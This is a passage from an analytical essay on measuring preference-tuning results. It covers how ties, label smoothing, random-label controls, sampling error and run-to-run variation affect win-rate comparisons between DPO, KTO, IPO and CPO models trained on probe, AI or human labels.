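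Two answers can also tie because they are equally bad. The Llama model with 73.0% ties on UltraFeedback won only 1.8% of comparisons against its random-label control and lost 91.8%. Random labels do not, on average, push a model trained with IPO or DPO away from its starting checkpoint, so IPO with the probe's labels seems to have made this model much worse. If the gold labels did similar damage, many of those ties were between two poor answers and are not evidence that the probe's labels are nearly as good as gold.

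At the other extreme, both answers may be as good as the judge can recognise. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, studied expert ratings of machine translations. For English to German, 53% of translation pairs had tied ratings, and in three-quarters of those ties the experts found no errors in either translation. Deutsch and colleagues expect ties to become more common as translation systems improve.

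Easy prompts have a similar effect. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. Roughly 30 to 40% of the votes in its three datasets were draws. GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 of the queries for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' overall ratings made almost no difference, except that draws were slightly less common among the most unequal tenth of pairings.

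Chatbot Arena treats a draw as a win plus a loss for each model, which pulls their ratings together. When Tang and colleagues ignored draws in updating the ratings, the ratings predicted later votes 0.5 to 3.0% better in relative terms, even though those votes still included draws. They conclude that a draw is more informative about the query than about the models. I would be cautious about applying this to two arms of one experiment. Their main dataset had 55 models from many developers, and two such models can have similar ratings but write very different answers, whereas two arms from the same checkpoint may write almost identical ones.

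The win-tie rate also depends on the judge. The small judges that Galatolo and Beloucif tried first, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, gave many ties. Suppose a good judge gives a model 40% wins and 60% losses. A weaker judge that can't decide a random half of the comparisons would give it 20% wins, 50% ties and 30% losses. The model's win-tie rate would rise from 40% to 70% because the judge was worse.

Some ties come from inconsistent judgments. An AI judge may favour whichever answer it reads first, so researchers often ask it twice, swapping the order of the answers. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, did this with ChatGPT and recorded a tie whenever the preference flipped. This is a sensible way to handle an order effect, but a judge who always picks the first answer then produces 100% ties, which gives both models a win-tie rate of 100%. Li and colleagues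 also asked twice when labelling training pairs, but averaged the two sets of scores, so one answer could still win despite a small reversal. Galatolo and Beloucif do not state whether they swapped the order or what they told the judge about ties.

People can declare a tie only if the form allows it. Bansal and colleagues let their annotators answer "equal", and Galatolo and Beloucif allowed ties in their human evaluation. In that evaluation, Llama 3.2 3B tuned by DPO on probe labels won 28.1% of comparisons with its random-label control, tied 43.8% and lost 28.1%. Its win-tie rate was therefore 71.9%, although it won no more often than it lost. If the form had required a choice, that rate would probably have been close to 50%. The Llama result doesn't support Galatolo and Beloucif's statement that DPO with probe labels clearly beat random labelling in this evaluation. The statement is more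 defensible for Gemma 3 4B, the other model they tested with DPO, which won 42.0% and lost 28.0%.

### Label smoothing and models that stay close to the checkpoint

A change to the training method can also increase ties. Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023, treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ instead of as certain. Let $m = \beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]$ be the margin, the quantity inside the logistic function in the DPO loss. The smoothed loss for one pair is

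$$\ell_\varepsilon(m) = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - (1-\varepsilon)$, which is zero at

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

Without smoothing ($\varepsilon = 0$), a larger margin always lowers the loss, so there is no finite optimum. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.20 and increases beyond it. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the best margin is zero, and the loss is the same as the average loss under coin-flip labels.

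*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for converting these margins into probabilities. At the optimum, the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses is the reference model's ratio multiplied by $\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 3.5 billion for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 58 for $\varepsilon = 0.4$. These factors apply to whole responses, whose probabilities are products over many tokens. Spread evenly over 100 tokens, the change would be about 25% per token in the first case and 4% in the second. Strong smoothing therefore does little to push the model far from the reference model, although it doesn't strictly prevent this, since the probabilities of both responses could still rise or fall together.

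Galatolo and Beloucif tested smoothing with Qwen 3 0.6B on HH-RLHF, comparing DPO on probe labels with DPO on gold labels. The figures below are in percent or percentage points, except for the optimal margin.

| $\varepsilon$ | Optimal margin | W | T | L | Win-tie | Parity line | Decided | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 17.0 | 20.0 | 63.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 | 21.3 | −46.0 |
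| 0.1 | 2.20 | 18.4 | 24.4 | 57.2 | 42.8 | 62.2 | 24.3 | −38.8 |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 25.4 | 34.6 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 38.8 | −14.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 24.6 | 42.6 | 32.8 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 42.9 | −8.2 |

The reported win-tie rate rose from 37% to 67.2%. Ties account for 22.6 points of that 30.2-point gain, and wins for 7.6. Between $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the share of wins fell slightly, and the win-tie rate rose only because ties replaced losses. The probe model never reached the parity line.

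Smoothing did help, however. The net win rate improved from −46.0 to −8.2, and the extra ties explain only part of that. If they had replaced wins and losses in proportion, the decided win rate would have stayed at 21.3% and the net win rate would have improved only to about −33. The remaining 25 points came from a higher win rate in the comparisons the judge decided.

Smoothing could have produced the ties in at least two ways. It may have kept the probe model closer to the checkpoint that both models started from, so that more of their answers were alike. It may also have replaced some degenerate answers with ordinary ones, turning some losses into ties. Galatolo and Beloucif found that this small model sometimes produced degenerate text, and that with DPO it did so more often when trained on probe labels than on gold ones. If the first explanation is right, ties should also increase with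 a larger $\beta$, a lower learning rate or fewer updates, which would be easy to test.

The optimal margins also assume that training runs until the loss stops falling, but a single pass over 50,000 pairs may end well before that. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study noisy preference tuning after a finite number of steps for this reason.

Training on nearly tied pairs has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues had a translation model produce 32 translations of each Chinese sentence and scored them automatically. They paired the best translation with the worst to make a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores to make a tied pair, marking the higher-scoring one as the winner. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations worse and kept the model closer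 to its reference model. The formula above predicts the second result, because if neither response is really better, the true preference is 50% and the best margin is $\log(0.5/0.5) = 0$.

A labelling method that has to choose a winner in every pair will put many near-ties into the training data. Galatolo and Beloucif found that their probe's errors on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback were concentrated in pairs whose responses were similar in length, where they think the preference is most subjective. Researchers who suspect this problem can leave out close pairs, as the developers of Llama 3 did, or use a loss that allows for ties.

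### Models and rules for ties

The Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties, but statisticians extended it in two ways to include them around 1970. Let $d$ be the difference in reward between two responses, or in overall quality between two models.

Rao and Kupper assumed that judges cannot detect small differences. A judge perceives the difference with some random error and declares a tie unless it exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, so

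$$W = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad L = \sigma(-d - \alpha), \qquad T = 1 - W - L$$

Davidson instead required that ties leave the odds between winning and losing unchanged, so that $W/L = e^d$ as in Bradley-Terry. He made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the other two:

$$W = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad L = e^{-d}\,W, \qquad T = 2\nu\sqrt{W L}$$

Here $\nu$ controls how common ties are. Under Davidson's model, the decided win rate is $\sigma(d)$ however many ties there are, so leaving ties out is safe. But under Rao and Kupper's model, a less perceptive judge makes the decided win rate more extreme, because only larger perceived differences produce a verdict.

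Suppose $d = 1$ and equal models would tie half the time. Davidson's model gives 38.7% wins, 47.0% ties and 14.3% losses, for a decided win rate of 73.1%, the same as without ties. Rao and Kupper's model gives 47.5% wins, 41.5% ties and 10.9% losses, for a decided win rate of 81.3%. Under Rao and Kupper's model, two laboratories could therefore publish different decided win rates for the same pair of models if one laboratory's judges declare ties more readily.

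Chen and colleagues used both models to build versions of DPO that accept pairs marked as ties. The new losses push the margin up for clear pairs and towards zero for tied pairs. When trained with the tied pairs that had made ordinary DPO worse, both versions performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the reference model. They also learned to recognise ties. On held-out translations, with $\beta = 0.1$, the Rao-Kupper version correctly identified 71.7% of tied pairs, compared with 33.1% for ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs only.

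If the judge gives numerical scores, researchers must decide how small a difference counts as a tie. Deutsch and colleagues show how much this choice can matter when comparing automatic measures of translation quality. COMET-22, which predicts a decimal score, gave equal scores in 1.3% of English-to-German pairs, while a method that prompts GPT-4 for a score did so in 69.6%. A third measure, MaTESe, ranked 2nd of 18 under one standard correlation statistic and 16th under another, mainly because the two statistics treat ties differently.

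Their solution, tie calibration, has three steps:

1. Collect human ratings for some of the same items, including ties.
2. Choose a threshold, treat any two scores closer than the threshold as tied, and count how often the automatic verdict (better, worse or tied) matches the human one.
3. Repeat for every possible threshold and keep the one with the most matches.

After calibration, MaTESe ranked 4th. Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024) applied the procedure to instruction-following language models in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* On a three-point scale, 55.7% of human comparisons were ties, close to GPT-4's 52.4% when it had a reference answer. BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference text, produced 10.4% ties. They chose one threshold per measure across all tasks. If a task's human ratings were all tied, a threshold set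 for that task alone could grow until it turned every comparison into a tie.

A threshold from one dataset may not suit another. Deutsch and colleagues found that thresholds for Chinese-to-English translation transferred poorly between two years of data, probably because 23% of pairs were tied in one year and 41% in the other. Calibration can bring the judge's tie rate closer to that of people, but the win-tie rate at parity is still $(1+T)/2$, where $T$ is the tie rate.

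Clinical trials have the same problem when researchers compare each treated patient with each untreated one, first on the most serious outcome, such as death, and then on a less serious one, such as time in hospital. If neither outcome separates the two patients, the comparison is a tie. Three summaries are common: the win ratio $W/L$, the win odds $(W + T/2)/(L + T/2)$ and the net benefit $W - L$. For Llama 3.2 3B with IPO on UltraFeedback, the win ratio is 0.04, the win odds are 0.60 and the net benefit is −25 points. The win ratio ignores the 73.0% of comparisons that were ties, while the win odds count them as evidence of equality. All three summaries are below their neutral values, which are fixed, unlike the win-tie rate's.

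### Sampling error from the prompts

A judge sees only a sample of possible prompts, so any of these measures might have come out differently with other prompts. To find the likely error in the net win rate, score each comparison as +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The average score is $W - L$ and the average squared score is $W + L$, so with $n$ independent prompts the standard error is

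$$\text{SE}(W - L) = \sqrt{\frac{W + L - (W-L)^2}{n}}$$

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The standard error of the ties-as-half score is half as large.

Qwen 3 14B tuned with KTO on HH-RLHF is a less obvious case than the Llama one. The probe arm won 38.4% of comparisons against gold labels and lost 49.4%, so its net win rate was −11.0 points, although its win-tie rate of 50.6% could be mistaken for a draw. The standard error is $\sqrt{(0.878 - 0.012)/500}$, or 4.2 points, and the interval runs from about −19 to −3.

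The sign test gives a similar answer without the formula. It drops the ties and computes how likely such an uneven split would be if each decided comparison were a fair coin toss. Here the probe model had 192 wins and 247 losses. Dividing the difference by the square root of the total gives $55/\sqrt{439} = 2.6$, which corresponds to a probability of approximately 1%. Although the result looked like a draw, the probe model's loss was probably not due to sampling error.

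The same formula shows how many prompts an experiment needs. For a two-sided test at the 5% level to detect a true net difference $\delta$ with 80% probability, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. If it is fairly small, then

$$\delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{1-T}{n}}, \qquad n \approx \frac{7.85\,(1-T)}{\delta^2}$$

With 25% ties and 500 prompts, $\delta$ is 10.8 points, so an experiment of this size will often miss a net difference smaller than about 11 points (the gap between 43% wins and 32% losses, for example). It will detect a true difference of 5 points only about a quarter of the time. Detecting 5 points with 80% probability would take roughly 2,400 prompts.

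For a given win rate among non-tied comparisons, a test on $n$ prompts with tie rate $T$ has about the same power as one on $n(1-T)$ prompts without ties. Swapping prompts that both models handle equally well for harder ones can therefore be an easy way to get a clearer result, provided the harder prompts still represent the tasks that matter.

Human evaluations are usually much smaller. Galatolo and Beloucif give 250 as the total number of response pairs in one place and as the number behind each result in another. The reported percentages fit a total of 250 better, which would mean fewer pairs per result. For example, 28.1% matches 9 wins out of 32 but is impossible with 250 comparisons, where 70 wins would be 28.0% and 71 would be 28.4%. If the Llama result was 9 wins, 14 ties and 9 losses, the 95% interval for its net win rate runs from −26 to +26 percentage points. The result would then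 be no evidence that probe labels have an advantage, and only weak evidence that they don't.

The number of comparisons in a paper also matters, because some can pass a significance test by chance. The main tables in Galatolo and Beloucif's paper contain 140 comparisons with gold labels, random labels and the SFT checkpoint. About seven would pass a 5% test even if there were no real differences. A pattern that recurs across models and datasets is therefore more convincing than any single result.

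### When a win-tie rate is the right measure

Sometimes we only need to know how often a model did not lose. If labels from a probe are a hundred times cheaper than human ones, a model trained on them may be good enough even if it is slightly worse. In medicine, this is called a non-inferiority claim, meaning that the new treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than a stated margin.

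To make such a claim properly, researchers choose, before seeing the results, the largest net loss they would accept. They then check that the whole 95% interval for the net win rate is above that limit. In the label-smoothing experiment, the probe arm's best result was −8.2 points, with an interval from about −15 to −2, so it fails with a limit of 10 points and barely passes with a limit of 15. We can't determine either outcome from a win-tie rate of 67.2%. If researchers prefer to set the limit on the win-tie rate, for example by requiring a model to lose no more than 30% of comparisons, they should also publish the tie rate and the parity line.

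A non-inferiority claim also needs a judge that can tell good answers from bad ones. A judge that declares every comparison a tie produces a net win rate of zero and would pass any model at any margin. Researchers can guard against this by including a comparison with a known answer, for instance between the gold-label arm and a deliberately weakened model. If the judge can't separate those two, its ties in the main comparison are little evidence of non-inferiority.

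### Variation between training runs

The standard error above treats both models as fixed, so it measures how much the result might change with other prompts but not how much it might change if the researchers trained the models again. A second run would use a different order of pairs and different random starting values for the LoRA matrices. In a labelling experiment, it could also use another seed set of 500 pairs, which would produce a different probe and different labels for the whole pool. A claim about a labelling method needs to account for both kinds of variation, while a claim about two particular models needs to account only for the variation across prompts.

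Galatolo and Beloucif measured the probe's accuracy with three random seeds but report no repeated tuning runs. With IPO on HH-RLHF, the probe arm's net win rate against gold labels was +53.4 points for Llama 3.2 1B and −10.4 for Llama 3.2 3B. The standard errors are about 3 and 4 points, so the choice of prompts can't explain the 64-point gap. With one run per arm, we can't tell whether probe labels suit the smaller model better or one of the four training runs went unusually well or badly.

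Judging more prompts doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that the net win rate has a standard deviation of 5 points when both arms are retrained. With 25% ties and 500 prompts, sampling the prompts has a standard error of 3.9 points, so the combined standard error is $\sqrt{5^2 + 3.9^2} = 6.3$. Using ten times as many prompts would reduce it only to 5.1. Training each arm five times and averaging the results on the original 500 prompts would reduce it to 4.5 or less.

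Repeated training takes a long time for large models; the 14B runs took up to 47 hours each. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the runs for one or two small models and use the spread in their results as a rough guide for the rest. Each repeat should draw a new seed set, since the next user of the method will have a different group of 500 labels.

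## The same response pairs with different labels

To measure what labels contribute, researchers can train two models on the same response pairs and change only which response in each pair is labelled the winner. Both models start from the same SFT checkpoint and see the pairs in the same order, with the same loss, settings and number of updates. Dataset size can't explain a difference in their results, because both train on the same amount of data.

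### What the design isolates

Let $z_i$ be $+1$ if a label source prefers the first response in pair $i$ and $-1$ if it prefers the second, and let $\Delta_i$ be the first response's log-ratio minus the second's. The DPO loss for the pair is then $-\log\sigma(z_i\beta\Delta_i)$. Every $\Delta_i$ is zero at the SFT checkpoint, so the first gradient, taken over all $N$ pairs, is

$$-\frac{\beta}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\,\nabla\Delta_i$$

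When two label sources agree on a pair, that pair contributes the same amount to both arms. At the start of training, the arms therefore diverge only because of the pairs on which the sources disagree.

Suppose a labeller matches the gold label with the same probability $a$ on every pair. Its average label is $(2a-1)z_i$, so the expected gradient is $2a-1$ times the gradient with gold labels. For coin flips, this factor is zero. Galatolo and Beloucif report their probe's accuracy for three of their five models, which gives a factor of 0.15 to 0.23 on HH-RLHF and 0.51 to 0.58 on Nectar. These are rough guides, because real errors depend on the pair and training continues for hundreds of updates. Still, they suggest that on HH-RLHF the probe arm should end up closer to the random-label control than to the gold-label arm.

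A same-pairs comparison assumes that the pool already exists. Someone adapting a model to a small language community may not have 50,000 response pairs in that language, and the comparison doesn't show whether she could get them. It also doesn't measure what the labels cost. The gold-label arm uses a gold label for every pair, while the other arm may use only a few hundred, so the two arms can perform equally well even when their labelling costs are very different.

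### AI labels against human labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared human labels with those of PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model from 2023. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The researchers, a different group from the one behind the UltraChat experiment, fitted one reward model to the human labels and another to the AI labels, then used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model. Human raters ranked the resulting models' answers, with no ties allowed.

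| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against SFT checkpoint | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against SFT checkpoint | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

The figures are win rates for the first model named. None of the differences between AI and human labels was statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, raters marked each answer separately as harmless or harmful. They judged 64% of the SFT checkpoint's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained with human labels and 88% for the model trained with AI labels.

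The two sets of labels worked about equally well on the first two tasks even though they often disagreed. PaLM 2 Large matched the human label on 78% of the summary pairs where the human labeller had been confident, and on 69% of helpful dialogue pairs. Reward models trained on AI labels were also worse at predicting held-out human preferences than those trained on human labels, with 74.2% accuracy on summaries compared with 79.3%.

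However, the experiment changed more than the source of the labels. For summaries, Lee and colleagues started the two reward models from different checkpoints, choosing the better one for each. The AI labels were also probabilities, such as 60% for one response and 40% for the other, whereas each human label only named a winner. Probabilities show which pairs are close, so some of the AI arm's success may come from the form of its labels.

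They also compared AI labellers with each other. Labels from the smallest PaLM 2 matched people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, but the resulting model still beat the SFT checkpoint 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% in the main experiment. In another experiment, a better prompt raised agreement from 76.1% to 78.0%, and raters preferred the resulting model in 59% of direct comparisons. These results are hard to reconcile, because the 2-point gain in agreement made more difference than the 15-point loss. The better prompt appears to be the one from the main experiment, yet its model beat the checkpoint 67% of the time here, down from 71%, so differences of a few points between evaluations deserve little weight.

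In one arm, Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on human-labelled and AI-labelled summaries together. The resulting model won 71% of comparisons with the SFT checkpoint, against 74% for the model trained with human labels alone, and it won 48% of direct comparisons with that human-label model. Neither result showed a significant difference between the two models. The paper doesn't make clear whether the AI labelled new pairs or pairs that people had already labelled. If it relabelled the old ones, the mixed arm had a second label for each pair but no new text. Lee and colleagues suggest that a much larger AI-labelled set might have helped.

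They estimated the costs separately. At 2023 prices, labelling one summary pair cost about $0.06 with GPT-4 and $0.67 with a human annotation service.

### A small language model as the labeller

Tao and Li asked whether a far smaller model could do the same job. Their labeller was OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, and their main experiment had four steps:

1. They took 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, kept the human labels on half of them and hid the rest.
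2. They fine-tuned OPT-125M on the preferred responses in the labelled half, then ran DPO on the same half.
3. OPT-125M labelled the other half. For each response, they calculated the reward implied by DPO, with OPT-125M's own SFT checkpoint as the reference model. The response with the higher reward became the winner.
4. They fine-tuned a larger model on the winning responses and then ran DPO on the newly labelled pairs.

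The human-label arm trained on the same pairs as in step 4, with their original labels. A large reward model then scored both arms' answers to test prompts, and Tao and Li call the average score the gold reward. With OPT-1.3B as the larger model, the small model's labels gave a gold reward of 4.84 and the human labels 4.63. With OPT-13B, the scores were 6.91 and 6.69. The small model's labels also scored higher for the two OPT sizes in between, for Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, and for all four OPT sizes on TL;DR summaries.

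Those eleven wins are weaker evidence than they may seem, since many of the models learned from the same labels. When Tao and Li repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment with five random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with reported variances of 0.12 and 0.14. The gap of 0.14 therefore has a standard error of about 0.23, or about 0.08 if the reported variances are really standard deviations. Either way, the gap is less than two standard errors. Two other small labellers gave mixed results, with 4.55 for GPT-Neo-125M and 4.87 for Pythia-160M. The evidence supports the claim that a small model's labels can match human ones on this dataset, but not the claim that they are better.

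Part of the lead may also come from the SFT step, which depends on each arm's labels too. When Tao and Li skipped this step and started both arms from the same pretrained model, the scores were 3.83 and 3.77, so the lead shrank from 0.21 to 0.06.

The main result also showed no saving in human labels, because OPT-125M was trained on 50,000 of them and the human-label arm used another 50,000 from the other half of the data. The small model could save labels only when the labelled part was smaller, which Tao and Li tested with OPT-1.3B.

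| Share with human labels | Human labels for OPT-125M | Pairs in each arm | OPT-125M's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 6,250 | 93,750 | 4.31 | 4.37 |
| 1/8 | 12,500 | 87,500 | 4.72 | 4.74 |
| 1/4 | 25,000 | 75,000 | 4.78 | 4.69 |
| 1/2 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 4.84 | 4.63 |

The numbers of pairs follow from the definition of the human-label arm, which trains on the whole pool with its original labels. At a share of 1/16, 6,250 human labels did almost as well as 93,750. The last column makes this large apparent saving less certain, because the human-label arm scored lower with 93,750 pairs than with 50,000, and more data of the same kind should not make a model worse. The most likely explanation is that scores vary from run to run by at least as much as the gaps between the two columns. OPT-125M also trained for the same number of steps at every share, so it trained on each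 labelled pair eight times as often at 1/16 as at 1/2.

Tao and Li also asked GPT-4 to compare the two arms for five of the larger models, and the win rates were close to 50%. Each comparison used only 100 prompts. Without ties, the 95% interval around a 50% win rate would run from about 40% to 60%, so each comparison could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either arm.

### Labels that contradict people

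OPT-125M's labels matched the human labels on 60.6% of the pool. Tao and Li trained separate copies of OPT-1.3B on the pairs where the two sets of labels agreed and on those where they disagreed. For comparison, they also reversed a random 39.4% of the human labels.

| Pairs and labels | Match with people | Gold reward | Gain over untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, OPT-125M's labels | 60.6% | 4.84 | +2.61 |
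| Only pairs where OPT-125M agreed with people | 100% | 4.78 | +2.56 |
| Only pairs where it disagreed, with its labels | 0% | 4.01 | +1.79 |
| All pairs, human labels, a random 39.4% reversed | 60.6% | 3.91 | +1.69 |
| Only the 60.6% left unreversed | 100% | 4.57 | +2.35 |
| Only the 39.4% reversed | 0% | 1.53 | −0.69 |

A model can thus gain 1.79 points when trained on labels that contradict people on every pair. This is less paradoxical because the baseline is the pretrained OPT-1.3B, before any fine-tuning. The gain therefore includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, which teaches a model to answer like an assistant even if the chosen response is often the worse one. Tao and Li give no score for the model after this step alone, so we can't subtract its effect from the 1.79.

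But fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained only on randomly reversed labels went through the same steps with the same number of pairs and ended up worse than the untuned model. The difference was the size of the reward gap within each pair. Where OPT-125M disagreed with people, its chosen responses had an average gold reward of 5.17 and its rejected ones 5.53. Across the whole pool, the responses that people chose scored about 1.5 points higher than those they rejected. DPO on OPT-125M's disagreements therefore pushed the model only weakly in the wrong direction, while DPO on randomly reversed labels taught it to prefer clearly worse answers. Those answers still averaged about 4.2, well above the untuned model's 2.2, so fine-tuning on them probably helped at first and DPO then more than undid the benefit.

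The same experiment tests how well label accuracy predicts a model's score. OPT-125M's labels and the human labels with random reversals both matched people on 60.6% of the same pairs, but the models trained on them scored 4.84 and 3.91, respectively. Errors on close pairs did far less harm than errors spread at random.

Labels that are 60.6% accurate, with random errors, are equivalent to correct labels on 21% of pairs and coin flips on the other 79%. A model trained on them still gained 1.69 points, about two-thirds of the 2.61 points gained with OPT-125M's labels. Much of the improvement over an untuned model evidently requires very little information about which response is better. Tao and Li did not train a model on fully random labels, which would have shown how much of the improvement requires no such information.

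Their explanation is that human labels are often wrong. When OPT-125M disagreed with people, the reward model agreed with OPT-125M in 44.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 46%. In one example, a user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The annotator preferred a reply that only asked what the user meant, while OPT-125M chose one that recommended kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage.

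Individual labels like this one do look mistaken, but the 44.3% figure means the reward model agreed with people slightly more often than with OPT-125M (random choice would give 50%). Tao and Li also asked GPT-4 to judge 100 of these disputed pairs ten times each. Its more common verdict on a pair made up 66% of the ten on average, compared with about 62% for ten tosses of a fair coin. Most of the disputed pairs were probably close calls where either label would do, which is enough to explain why two label sources that disagreed on 39% of pairs produced almost equally good models.

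### Coin flips as a control

Comparing a labelling method with human labels shows how close it comes to that standard, but we need a random-label control to tell whether its labels helped at all. Galatolo and Beloucif trained one for every combination of their five models, four tuning methods and three datasets. The table gives the probe arm's net win rate with DPO, in percentage points, converted from their win-tie rates.

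| Model | HH-RLHF, against gold | HH-RLHF, against random | HH-RLHF, against SFT | Nectar, against gold | Nectar, against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | −34.0 | +5.0 | +52.0 | −50.2 | +19.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −43.0 | +3.2 | +9.6 | −65.0 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −27.0 | +6.6 | +12.6 | −51.6 | +29.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −36.8 | +5.4 | +14.2 | −35.4 | +3.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | −46.0 | −3.4 | +15.0 | −43.6 | +9.2 |

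On HH-RLHF, training on the probe's labels worked barely better than training on random labels. The difference is within two standard errors of zero for each of the five models, and the smallest model did slightly worse with the probe's labels. The average lead is 3.4 points. If the five comparisons were independent, its standard error would be about 1.7, so there may be a small real effect, but the comparisons probably shared their prompts, which would make the true uncertainty larger. The probe arm trailed the gold-label arm by 27 to 46 points, roughly as expected from the probe's accuracy of about 60%.

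The probe is much more accurate on Nectar, and its labels did better there. All five models beat their random-label controls, three of them by more than two standard errors. They still lost heavily to models trained on gold labels, by more than we might expect when the probe is right on over 75% of pairs. One possible reason is that the probe's mistakes on Nectar were related to length, so they would not cancel out as random mistakes do. On UltraFeedback, where the probe is about as accurate as on HH-RLHF, four models beat their random-label controls by a small margin, 4.4 to 9.6 points, while Llama 3.2 1B lost to its control by 19.4.

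Galatolo and Beloucif cite the comparison with the SFT checkpoint as evidence that their method improves the model, and with DPO it does. But for every model, the probe's lead over the checkpoint is larger than its lead over random labels. With Qwen 3 14B, the probe leads the checkpoint by 52.0 points and random labels by 5.0. Random labels give DPO nothing to learn on average, so the random-label arm should have stayed close to the checkpoint and the two leads should have been similar. The gap suggests that training on the pool improved the 14B model even with random labels.

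We can't be certain of this, because win rates against different opponents don't always add up. The checkpoint comparison for Qwen 3 14B may also have used a different set of prompts, since its win-tie rate of 80.9% is impossible with 500 prompts. Comparing the random-label arm directly with the checkpoint would settle the matter and require no further training.

With KTO, by contrast, a large lead over random labels can overstate how much the probe's labels improved the model. The probe arm beat random labels by 12 to 72 points on HH-RLHF and by as much as 96.6 on Nectar. On HH-RLHF, however, it beat the SFT checkpoint by only 2 to 20 points with four models and lost to it with the fifth. For Gemma 3 4B, the lead was 72.0 points over random labels but only 2.2 over the checkpoint, so training on random labels had evidently made the model much worse.

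The KTO loss may explain why. For a response with log-ratio $s$, let $u = \beta(s - s_0)$, where $s_0$ is a reference point that KTO estimates from the data. If desirable and undesirable responses have equal weight, the loss is $1-\sigma(u)$ for a desirable response and $1-\sigma(-u)$ for an undesirable one. Averaged over a coin flip, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[1-\sigma(u)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1-\sigma(-u)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

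whatever the value of $u$. The average DPO loss under coin flips is lowest at the checkpoint, so it pulls a drifting model back. The average KTO loss is flat and does nothing to stop the drift. A large lead over random labels may therefore mean that the control collapsed, and researchers can rule this out by comparing both arms with the checkpoint.

### The order check

If an experiment works as intended, gold labels should beat the labelling method, which should beat random labels. Galatolo and Beloucif's published tables include both comparisons, so we can count how often this order holds. Each cell below covers five models.

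| Tuning method | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 of 15 |
| DPO | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 of 15 |
| CPO | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 of 15 |
| IPO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 15 |

The count is based only on which arm won more comparisons, so some of the passes could be due to chance. Even so, IPO's results clearly differ from those of the other methods. The probe's labels beat gold labels in nine of the sixty settings, and eight of those nine used IPO.

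A labelling method can beat gold labels because the gold labels are noisy, or because the judge may favour the same kinds of responses as the method. It is much harder to explain why random labels would beat a method that is right more often than not. If the method beats gold labels and random labels beat the method, the training is the first thing to suspect.

### Why IPO reverses the order

With IPO on Nectar and UltraFeedback, random labels beat the probe's labels in all ten settings. The table again gives the probe arm's net win rate in percentage points.

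| Model | Nectar, against gold | Nectar, against random | UltraFeedback, against gold | UltraFeedback, against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | −7.4 | −77.2 | −11.0 | −66.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −29.8 | −52.2 | −59.6 | −63.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +5.2 | −77.2 | −25.0 | −90.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +71.8 | −57.2 | +45.6 | −75.0 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | +31.2 | −33.8 | +33.0 | −16.6 |

In five of the ten settings, the expected order is completely reversed, with random labels ahead of the probe's and the probe's ahead of gold. Galatolo and Beloucif focus on the comparison with gold labels. They conclude that IPO is the most robust of the four methods and tolerates noisy labels, while DPO overfits to them. They also call the results on these two datasets very similar to those on HH-RLHF, with the probe's labels often beating random ones. That description fits the other three tuning methods but not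 IPO.

The losses to random labels suggest a different explanation, namely that IPO training was unstable and damaged the models whenever the labels gave them something to learn. This is an inference, but the form of the loss makes it plausible. For a pair with label $z$, the IPO loss is $\big(z\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$. Averaged over a coin flip, it becomes

$$\Delta^2 + \frac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

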